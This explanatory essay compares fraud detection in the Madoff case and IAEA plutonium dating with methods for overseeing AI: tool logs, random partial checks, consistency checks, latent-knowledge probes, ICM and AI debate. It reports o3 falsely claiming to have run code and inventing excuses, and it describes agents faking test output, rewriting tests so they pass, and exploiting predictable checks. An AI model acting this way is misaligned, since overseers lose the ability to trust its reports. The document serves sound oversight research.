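The consultants checked the holdings of one client, the fund Fairfield Sentry, in 14 large companies. According to Madoff's trade confirmations, the fund held 35,682,300 shares in those companies on 26 January 2005. DTC's records showed 90,200 for Madoff's whole firm, nearly 400 times fewer. The consultants thought that most of those 90,200 shares belonged to the firm's genuine business of trading with other brokers.

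They also compared four days of trading in March 2005 for another group of funds, Kingate, with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to the market. On 14 March, Kingate's statements showed it buying and selling 1,643,600 shares in the software company Oracle, but the firm had reported only about 136,850. For every company on every day they checked, the statements showed two to twelve times as many shares as the firm had reported. An honest firm would have reported more shares than Kingate's statements showed, because its reports would also include trades for its other customers.

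Only regulators and the organisations that run the market could obtain these records, so the SEC could check Madoff's claim that he had bought the shares, but Kingate, its auditors and the people whose money he held could not. In a 1992 examination, SEC staff asked Madoff, rather than DTC, for DTC's records. In December 2003, staff drafted a letter asking for trading data but never sent it.

Madoff expected a call to DTC to expose him after he gave investigators his account number there in 2006, but nobody checked his trading. The ABA Journal quotes his thinking at the time: "Monday morning, they'll call DTC and this will be over."

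The SEC examiners noticed that Madoff contradicted himself. In 2005 he told them that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said that he had stopped using options, which conflicted with press reports and a complaint the SEC had received. The examiners wrote some of this down, accepted his explanations of how he traded, and closed the examination. Madoff had lied carelessly, but his contradictions had no effect because the examiners never took their doubts to anyone else.

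Like Psalmanazar with his crooked chimneys, Madoff had an excuse for the evidence missing from the American records. He told the examiners that he traded in Europe before the New York market opened, and neither DTC's data nor the market's reports would include those trades. But the consultants point out that London added only four hours of trading, from 4 to 8 a.m. New York time, when few people traded American shares. Madoff would have had to trade several hundred thousand shares of each company during those hours.

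The examiners could have tested the excuse too. They did write to Barclays, the bank that Madoff said handled his London trades. Barclays replied that his firm had recently opened an account but that it had no recent transactions, and that a sister company also had dealings with a Madoff business. The examiners never contacted the sister company.

Even a letter to DTC might not have exposed the fraud if it asked about the wrong day. On some days, Fairfield's money was supposedly all in US Treasury bills. Foreign institutions can hold those, so the consultants thought that examiners might never have reached a definite total. To find that shares were missing, an examiner had to ask about a day when Madoff claimed to own some.

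### Dating North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave its first list of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting such material to weapons. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that, in the accompanying account, officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation, or campaign, in the spring of 1990.

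The inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States then analysed the samples.

The glove boxes contained traces that could be dated. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount starts again from almost nothing. If t is the number of years since the separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about 2^(t/14.3) − 1. (Americium also decays, but too slowly to matter here.)

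| Time since separation | Americium-241 atoms per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 10.2 |
| 3 years | 15.7 |

Plutonium that North Korea separated in the spring of 1990 should therefore have had a ratio of about 10:100 in the spring of 1992. The IAEA's results instead suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in different campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

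A single sample could mislead the analysts. Traces of plutonium from 1989 and 1991, mixed in equal parts, would look almost exactly like plutonium from 1990. Incomplete purification would leave some old americium behind and make the plutonium look older than it was. But neither error could make plutonium from 1990 look as though it came from 1991, because that would require somebody to have removed americium from it after 1990.

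Another measurement was the share of plutonium-240 in the plutonium. In a reactor, uranium turns into plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays there, the more of that plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. If all the plutonium had come from the same few rods, the product and the traces in the waste and glove boxes should have contained the same share of plutonium-240. They did not, which implied that North Korea had processed other rods. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer, or more intensely, than North Korea claimed.

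North Korea wrote the declaration and chose which plutonium to present, but it could not change the isotopes in the glove boxes. It may not have known how much a laboratory could learn from a wipe, just as Yudkowsky didn't know what a geologist could learn from a pebble. When inspectors asked for samples of the most radioactive waste, the technicians had to improvise a way to reach it.

### North Korea's reply

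North Korea answered that the plutonium in the waste didn't match because waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the new waste. It also said the IAEA had overestimated the irradiation by ignoring differences between parts of the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies. The explanations didn't account for the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records to support them.

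The IAEA could tell that the declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium North Korea had separated. The extra plutonium would amount to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but might be several kilograms if it came from the main reactor. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out either "grams or kilograms". Albright, who also draws on intelligence, estimates that North Korea may have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

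Testing the waste might have settled the amount. American satellite photographs showed two sites that North Korea seemed to have disguised, including a two-storey building whose lower floor had been buried. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992 and seen only one storey. When they asked to go below ground, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it later suspended.

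North Korea objected that the photographs came from the United States, which it regarded as an enemy, and called the intelligence a fabrication. A source can be independent of the speaker and still have a reason to lie about him. Fontaney's evidence against Psalmanazar had the same weakness for listeners who distrusted Jesuits. The IAEA answered that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration. North Korea could not dismiss those as American inventions as easily, because the IAEA had collected them itself.

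### When an AI reports on its own work

An AI agent, which carries out tasks by giving commands to other programs, usually finishes by writing a summary of what it did. A user who reads only the summary is relying on the agent's own account, as Madoff's investors relied on statements from his firm.

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model often claimed to have run code when the testers had given it no way to run any. When one user asked for a large random prime number, o3 claimed to have generated and tested one with a program. The user replied that the number wasn't prime. The model blamed a copying mistake and said it could not recover the real prime because it had closed the program. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside the chat.

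Two facts contradicted this story. Anyone with a computer can test whether a number is prime, but this checks only the answer. If o3 had happened to give a real prime, its claim about the program would still have been false. The testers knew this because they had decided which tools the model had.

Transluce suggested one reason for the inventions. OpenAI's system removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record to check and may have produced a plausible account. If so, o3 was more like a witness who fills gaps in his memory than like Marta, who knows where she was. Either way, asking o3 again how it had found the number would not have shown the user whether it had run any code.

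OpenAI used a similar method when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its researchers removed the images from questions about images and counted how often a model answered confidently anyway. They reported rates of about 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5. They needed no expertise about the images to score these answers, because they knew the model couldn't see them.

### What a tool log can prove

When an agent gives a command, a separate program usually runs it and records both the command and the result. If the agent cannot change this log, it is independent evidence of whether the agent gave the command. An agent's claim to have run 200 tests is false if the log has no entry for them, just as Marta's claim to have taken the train is false if the gate log has no entry for her card.

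The log is weaker evidence of what the result means, because the agent may have written the text that the log records. For example, the agent could run a one-line program that prints "200 tests passed", and the log would correctly record that the program ran and printed those words. The agent could also rewrite the tests so that any code passes them. The overseer can avoid both problems by running his own copy of the tests on the finished code, on a machine the agent has never used.

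Some agents can also change files on the computer that stores the log. The log is then no more independent than the fake DTC reports, even if the agent has never changed it, because the overseer can't tell whether it has. Claims about the physical world would have the same problem if an AI controlled the gauges and cameras its overseer relies on.

Logs often also include the agent's written reasoning. Keeping this in a secure file stops the agent from changing it later, but the agent still wrote it. Similarly, a transcript of Marta's interview proves what she told the detective on Friday, but not where she was on Thursday.

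### How much can a questioner learn by checking part of a story?

An overseer rarely has time to check everything. Suppose an agent's report makes forty claims, five of them false. The overseer checks each claim independently with probability 0.1, and a check always exposes a false claim. Each false claim goes undetected with probability 0.9, so all five go undetected with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the overseer checks each claim with probability 0.3 instead, that probability falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

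| Chance that the overseer checks each claim | One false claim escapes | All five escape | All twenty escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 30% | 70% | 17% | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | about 1 in a million |
| Any, if the speaker knows which claims he will check | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As with connected facts, a liar who tells few lies is safest. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false claim, the overseer must check about 45% of the report if it contains five false claims, and 95% if it contains only one.

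If the overseer finds no errors in the claims he checks, he can also revise his estimate of whether the others are true. Suppose he began by thinking the report was equally likely to be entirely true or to contain five false claims. If he checks 10% of the claims at random and finds nothing wrong, the probability of five false claims falls from 50% to 37%. If he checks 30%, it falls to 14%. If the speaker knew which claims he would check, it stays at 50% however many he checks, because a liar would have made sure those were true.

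A speaker can exploit this by guessing what will be checked. Kugel could guess that people would compare trades with newspaper prices, and Marta could guess that nobody would trace cash. An AI might come to do something similar through training. If overseers always check whether its code works but never whether it describes its tests accurately, training will correct false claims about the code but not about the tests. Training may even reinforce false claims about the tests if they make the report look better.

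Random selection also can't test claims that have no record behind them. If three of the five false claims are about alternatives the agent says it considered and rejected, only the other two can be checked. When each checkable claim has a 30% chance of being checked, both go unchecked 49% of the time. Even if the overseer checks every claim he can, the three without records go undetected.

Madoff's 2005 examiners also left most of his story unchecked. They concentrated on whether he was exploiting his clients' orders to make money for himself, which assumed that the orders existed. His firm had a genuine trading business as well, with real shares at DTC. An examiner could have confirmed any number of those trades without learning whether the ones on the clients' statements had happened.

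A good check uses evidence from a source independent of the speaker. The speaker must not be able to predict which claims will be checked. Every part of the story that matters must be open to checking, and enough of it must be checked to make a lie risky. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners check samples of a firm's trades or balances with outside parties whenever somebody alleges fraud. That would make the evidence independent, but whether the checks would also be unpredictable and cover enough of the story depends on who picks the samples and from which accounts.

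North Korea's agreement with the IAEA provided for independent measurements and random sampling, but the inspectors still lost an important check in 1994. North Korea had shut down its main reactor for 70 to 100 days in 1989, long enough to have replaced some or all of the fuel, but said that nearly all the original fuel was still inside. In the spring of 1994, when North Korea was about to empty the reactor, the inspectors wanted to test this claim by measuring a few hundred rods from particular positions. They needed to know each rod's position because irradiation varies across a reactor, so a rod's irradiation alone doesn't show how many years it spent there.

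North Korea offered to let the inspectors sample the rods once they were in a storage pond. The inspectors could then have chosen rods and measured them themselves, but they would have had only North Korea's word for where in the reactor each rod had been, and they refused. By 2 June, according to Albright, North Korea had removed so much of the fuel that the inspectors could no longer select the rods they needed.

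## Can an AI be judged by whether its answers agree with one another?

An overseer without logs or measurements to check can still ask an AI several related questions and compare the answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, using a chess program that plays better than any human and language models whose forecasts nobody could check yet.

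Each of their checks starts with questions whose correct answers must be related in a way that a person can verify. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of those forecasts is wrong. The questioner can see this without knowing anything about the team, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

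### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

The chess program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1, a certain loss for the player about to move, to 1, a certain win. No human can tell whether 0.3 is the right rating for a difficult position, but a beginner can see that some positions must have equal ratings. If a board has no pawns and neither king can castle, turning it by 90 degrees makes no difference to the game. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change that player's prospects.

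| What should leave the rating unchanged | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Giving each player the other's position | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

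Large contradictions were rare, about 180 among the 200,000 boards in the first row, but some revealed blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it. The move allowed White to force checkmate.

When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6, or roughly 30 to 47% for each doubling of the search. When they replaced random sampling of boards with a program that repeatedly altered boards to make the contradictions larger, they found up to nine times as many failures. As AIs improve, overseers may have to rely more on this kind of targeted search to find contradictions.

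### Forecasts and bail decisions

The language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, contradicted themselves far more often. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first rule, that means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
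| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of totals and records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule applies to questions such as how many people will have climbed Everest by 2028 and by 2032, where the later number can't be smaller. The two products in the fourth rule must be equal because each is the probability that A and B both happen.

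Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question, then answer the two together. Its violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the second rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on the fourth. They regard this as a small piece of evidence that improving an AI on one consistency check doesn't make it more consistent in general. If so, training an AI on a known list of checks could make it pass them without making it much more reliable.

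In one test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from real American records. In 78 cases it refused bail to the suspect but granted it to an invented one who was identical except for a worse criminal record.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks might one day expose dishonest AIs as well as mistaken ones, assuming that consistency is easier for an AI that tells the truth. That assumption is the first view of the liar's burden. Their experiments don't test it, and the contradictions they found look like ordinary mistakes.

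### What newer models do

Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, tested five models from 2025. Each model wrote two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 well-known films, and later judged the same statements without seeing its own labels. The models rarely contradicted themselves. Their definite answers matched their earlier labels at rates ranging from 91.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner to 98.9% for GPT-5.

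In another test, a user chatted with a model about a film and then asked, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" GPT-5 confirmed the scene in 46.1% of the films, and in 67.9% if the user pressed the point. Dutta and colleagues estimate that only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler, so GPT-5 must have accepted a nonexistent scene in at least a third of them. Claude Opus 4 confirmed the scene in only 7.8%. An overseer who only asked GPT-5 to mark its own statements would have thought it almost perfectly consistent about films.

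Low scores on a series of questions can also exaggerate inconsistency. Thomas (2026), in *ChaosBench-Logic*, put 621 yes-or-no questions about mathematical systems to four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering directly, they got 91 to 94% of the questions right, but only 67 to 76% of the conversations, each three to six questions long, entirely right. A model that gets 92% of its answers right and makes unrelated mistakes would get 78% of three-question conversations and 61% of six-question ones entirely right. Unrelated mistakes would therefore produce conversation scores about this low even if the models never contradicted themselves.

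### What an AI proves by passing

An AI can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If the engineer runs 300 checks on the AI's answers about the dam and finds no contradiction, he can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar checks would find one. He can't put a similar limit on how many of the answers are false. If the AI believes that the concrete is 50% stronger than it is, it may overstate the strength of every joint by the same proportion. It will then rank the joints correctly and give the same strengths in all forty wordings, even though every strength is wrong.

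### Contrast-Consistent Search

Some researchers have tried to use consistency to find true answers as well as to catch errors. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called **Contrast-Consistent Search**, which examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. These may record whether the text is true even when the model's answers are false, and the method searches for that record without using any correct answers.

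1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Feed all the texts to the model and collect the activations. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the two groups no longer differ simply because of their last word.
3. Build a probe, a small formula that turns the activations for a text into a number between 0 and 1. The aim is for this number to be the probability that the text is true. Call it p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
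4. Adjust the probe until its loss, averaged over all the questions, is as small as possible.

The loss for one question has two terms:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is zero when the probe assigns one of the two texts a zero probability of being true.

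| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Burns and colleagues needed both terms in their loss. With only the consistency term, a probe could reach zero loss by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and with only the confidence term, it could do so by giving every text a probability of 0.

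The probes were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, and the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the text with several questions that had been answered wrongly. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe stayed above 82%. This suggested that an overseer might be able to get accurate information from inside a model even when its answers are false.

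But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that calls every true text false and every false text true scores as well as one that gets everything right. Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe and reported the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without the correct answers, in principle.

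### Probes that find something other than the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has a more serious problem. Any feature that each question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of words, can define a value h that is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the others. A probe could then give the "Yes" text h and the "No" text 1 − h.

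1. The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is [h − h]², or 0.
2. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the second term is 0 too.
3. The loss is therefore 0, and no probe can do better.

A probe that counts words can score as well as one that detects truth, and so can a probe for any other yes-or-no feature that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation. This is the alternative systems objection, that any coherent story has equally coherent rivals, applied to probes.

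The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will produce them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this by having a language model classify film reviews as positive or negative. They told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review. The trained probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews themselves.

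Two standard statistical methods that don't use the loss made the same mistake. One of them looks for the direction in which the activations vary most, and Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that it works 97 to 98% as well as Contrast-Consistent Search on the original questions. So consistency may have contributed little even where Contrast-Consistent Search succeeded. All these methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth.

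Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents a person as believing. In the case of the dam, an AI could represent both how strong a joint is and how strong the engineer thinks it is. Both are consistent under negation, and a probe that found the second would only tell the engineer what he already believed.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

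Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper mainly by researchers at Anthropic, got much better results with a different kind of consistency. They used pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. Their method, **Internal Coherence Maximization** (ICM), labels a large set of claims as true or false and prefers labels that the model could guess from one another. This quality, called mutual predictability, has a simple score:

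score = the sum, over all claims, of log P(this claim's label, given all the other claims and their labels)

The researchers find each probability by showing the model the other labelled claims and measuring how likely it is to give this claim the label it already has.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The third is that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth is the reverse. With made-up probabilities, the score could work like this:

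| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the other three | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.4 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | 4 × ln 0.3 = −4.8 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | 4 × ln 0.6 = −2.0 |

The labels in the last row are consistent with one another, since they always mark the worse option as more harmless. They can still get a low score, because the model has learned from its training text what "harmless" means. The loss in Contrast-Consistent Search cannot distinguish a set of correct answers from the same set with every answer reversed.

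ICM also penalises contradictions, such as calling both of the first two claims true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps changes that raise the total score, and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels and test it on new examples.

| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on ICM's labels | Contrast-Consistent Search |
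|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The supplied labels were the correct answers, except in the third task, where they came from human annotators. In the fourth task, human judges were right only about 60% of the time, so an overseer who relied on their labels would have taught the model to do worse than it could. The researchers knew the right answers for this task only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

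They also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. The score came from another Anthropic model, so it partly measures agreement between two AIs from the same company.

### When ICM fails

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing the model had learned connected a poem's quality with the sun. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM almost always failed at the task of comparing replies, because it gave every comparison the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless.

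In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) prove that choosing the answers a pretrained model can most easily predict together gives a stronger guarantee of accuracy when the model more closely matches whatever process produced the correct answers. They argue that other methods that use no correct answers, including debate between AIs, work for the same reason.

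This fits Olsson's proof that agreement between reports doesn't make them more likely to be true unless each report has some credibility of its own. ICM's labels start with some credibility because the model was trained on a lot of text by people who were trying to be right about arithmetic and popular myths. For a question about a new type of dam, that text may contain no answer, or it may contain a mistake that many engineers share.

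Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how far the results depend on tidy data. They used questions with a distracting feature more prominent than truth, sets with many more answers of one kind than of the other, and questions that the model could not answer. No method they tried did reliably well on all three. According to their full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the distracting features hurt all the methods. Combining several predictors helped with some of these but not all. They think that earlier tests, on idealised data, may have made such methods look better than they are. They also warn that, without correct answers to compare with, an overseer might not notice when a method fails.

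*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also used ICM, in this case to infer opinions. The model had to predict how people in different countries would answer survey questions, and it was right 71.7% of the time with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the real survey answers. ICM improved the predictions a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made the predictions for Brazil worse. The results show that coherence can lead to whichever point of view the researcher asks about, so an overseer who wants the truth about a dam has to hope that the model takes truth to be the point of view in question.

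### 96% consistent and 43% accurate

Researchers can measure how far an AI's consistency differs from its accuracy by asking it questions with known answers. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed four commercial AIs, through their ordinary chat websites, the kind of eye chart that opticians use for people who can't read Roman letters. Each chart had 61 capital Es in different sizes, each facing left, right, up or down. In an eye test, the patient says which way each one faces.

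On four of the charts all the Es faced the same way, so a consistent reader should give the same answer 61 times. Wasif and colleagues counted how often each AI did this, whether or not the answer was right. They measured accuracy over all the E charts. The figures here are for the AIs' default "Fast" mode.

| AI | Gave every E on a uniform chart the same direction | Read the direction correctly |
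|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 100% | 76.3% |
| Grok | 98% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 96% | 43.0% |

Gemini read the chart of right-facing Es almost perfectly. It read none of the upward-facing Es correctly, 1.4% of the downward-facing ones and 11.0% of the left-facing ones. When it was wrong, it usually answered "right". Claude misread all the upward-facing Es, usually as facing down. An overseer who trusted any AI that gave the same answer to identical letters would have accepted all four.

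The four AIs may score differently when used in other ways. Given the same detailed instructions, Claude read 98.6% of the Es correctly through Anthropic's programming interface, but only 71.7% on the website.

### A false number that fits

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (October 2026), Madiraju tested whether AIs notice when a question contains an unsupported claim. He took school maths problems that lacked a fact needed for the answer and added an invented claim to each. The claim either supplied a number that the model could use in a calculation or didn't, and it concerned either a person in the problem or somebody new. He used 150 questions for each of the four combinations.

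In one problem, the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars. The model replied that the total couldn't be worked out because the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42. The problem didn't support the claim about Ohio or the claim about the price.

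Madiraju ran the test on four small models, the largest with 26 billion parameters. When the claim was usable, every model was less likely to point out that the question was unanswerable, by 8 to 30 percentage points. For claims about a person in the problem, the gap was 30 points for the smallest model and 12 for the largest, so it may be smaller still in larger commercial models.

A person might also answer $42, taking "given that" as an instruction to assume the price. Madiraju accepts this objection, since he hadn't told the models to reject claims from outside the problem. But in another test the false number contradicted the problem itself. He deleted or changed one intermediate number in a worked solution, then let the smallest model finish. When the number was near the end, the model reached the correct answer 97.9% of the time if it had been deleted and 34.5% of the time if it had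 been changed. The model pointed out the wrong numbers 34% of the time, although it could have found them by redoing the sums.

An overseer might ask a second AI to look for faults like these. Madiraju gave the models worked solutions containing an invented fact and asked whether the answer followed. The largest model rejected 29.3% of them, and none of the others rejected more than 22%.

### When different AIs make the same mistake

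Agreement between two AIs is weaker evidence that they are right if they share errors, just as agreement between two witnesses was weaker evidence if one had copied the other. Suppose each AI is right 80% of the time on questions with four possible answers. If their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly across the three wrong answers, they will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer only 1.3% of the time. When they agree, they will be right 98% of the time.

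Now suppose that whenever the first AI is wrong, the second makes the same mistake half the time and is right the other half. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree on 80% of questions instead of 65%, and when they agree, they are right only 87.5% of the time. An overseer who saw only the answers might think the second pair was better.

The four AIs that read the eye charts all gave the same direction for 31.8% of the Es in Fast mode and 43.8% in the slower "Thinking" mode. These figures include correct answers, so they are not rates of shared error. Grok and Gemini did share a tendency to err towards "right", while Claude tended to err towards "down".

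Comparing the AIs with each other still worked much better than comparing each with itself. Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer for each E, across all the AIs and both modes, and counted how often each AI agreed with it. Gemini agreed 44.2% of the time in Fast mode, close to its true accuracy of 43.0%, and GPT agreed 97.2% of the time, compared with a true accuracy of 97.0%. The match looks slightly better than it should because each AI's own answers helped decide which was most common. Wasif and colleagues warn that the method would mislead if most of the AIs shared a bias.

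Dutta and colleagues had each AI judge the others' statements about films as well as its own. Claude Opus 4 disagreed with 6.6% of its own earlier labels, while the other four AIs each disagreed with between 12.7% and 15.3% of them. Some of the extra disagreements may be the other AIs' mistakes, but when two AIs disagree about a clear statement, one of them is wrong. Asking Claude alone would have exposed about half as many conflicts as asking one of the other AIs.

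## Do AI debates find the truth better when the judge can look up some of the facts?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two equally capable AIs answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and the AIs learn by playing many such games. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This resembles the view that lying is always harder than telling the truth, but here the liar faces an opponent that knows as much as it does and wins by exposing it.

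One of their examples shows how a debate can shrink a hard question until the judge can settle it with one check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count them. Alice has to say how many of them are below 500,000 and how many are above, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob, who can count primes, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it the same way. After twenty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

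Irving and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems, including who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. They present this as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real AIs don't play perfectly.

### A judge who sees six pixels

Another small experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only four or six bright pixels of each image. Two other programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixel to reveal.

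| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | Debate, liar must name his digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The random pixels are not quite a fair comparison for the last column, because there the judge chose between two digits instead of ten. But the researchers also let the liar try all nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. Making the liar commit to one digit helped the judge a lot, just as it helps a detective to ask Marta how she travelled before showing her the gate log.

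The lying debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. If it could have, it might have supplied three pixels from a perfect 8, and the judge couldn't have told them from real ones. Irving and colleagues write that debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie", and that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin.

In many of the lies that worked, the dishonest debater claimed that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The researchers think they succeeded because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. To prove that a digit is not an 8, the honest debater would need to show a dark pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

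In a version for people, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to a judge who can't see the photograph. Alice might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, might say it is a blade of grass, and Alice can reply that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. A player can also state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If the statement is false, the other player can reveal the pixel and win, so by not revealing it he admits that the statement is true. The judge may see only two pixels, or none, but the players can't safely lie about any pixel. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult when they played informally, but they ran no formal test.

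### Questions about a story that the judge has not read

Later researchers replaced the image with a science-fiction story of several thousand words. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only a question about it and two possible answers. Each debater defends one answer and can quote short passages, which the software marks as genuine if they match the text.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AIs as debaters and tested both people and AIs as judges. Both teams compared debate with **consultancy**, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions.

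| Experiment | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge who can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | not tested | 74% | 84% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89%, from an earlier study |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

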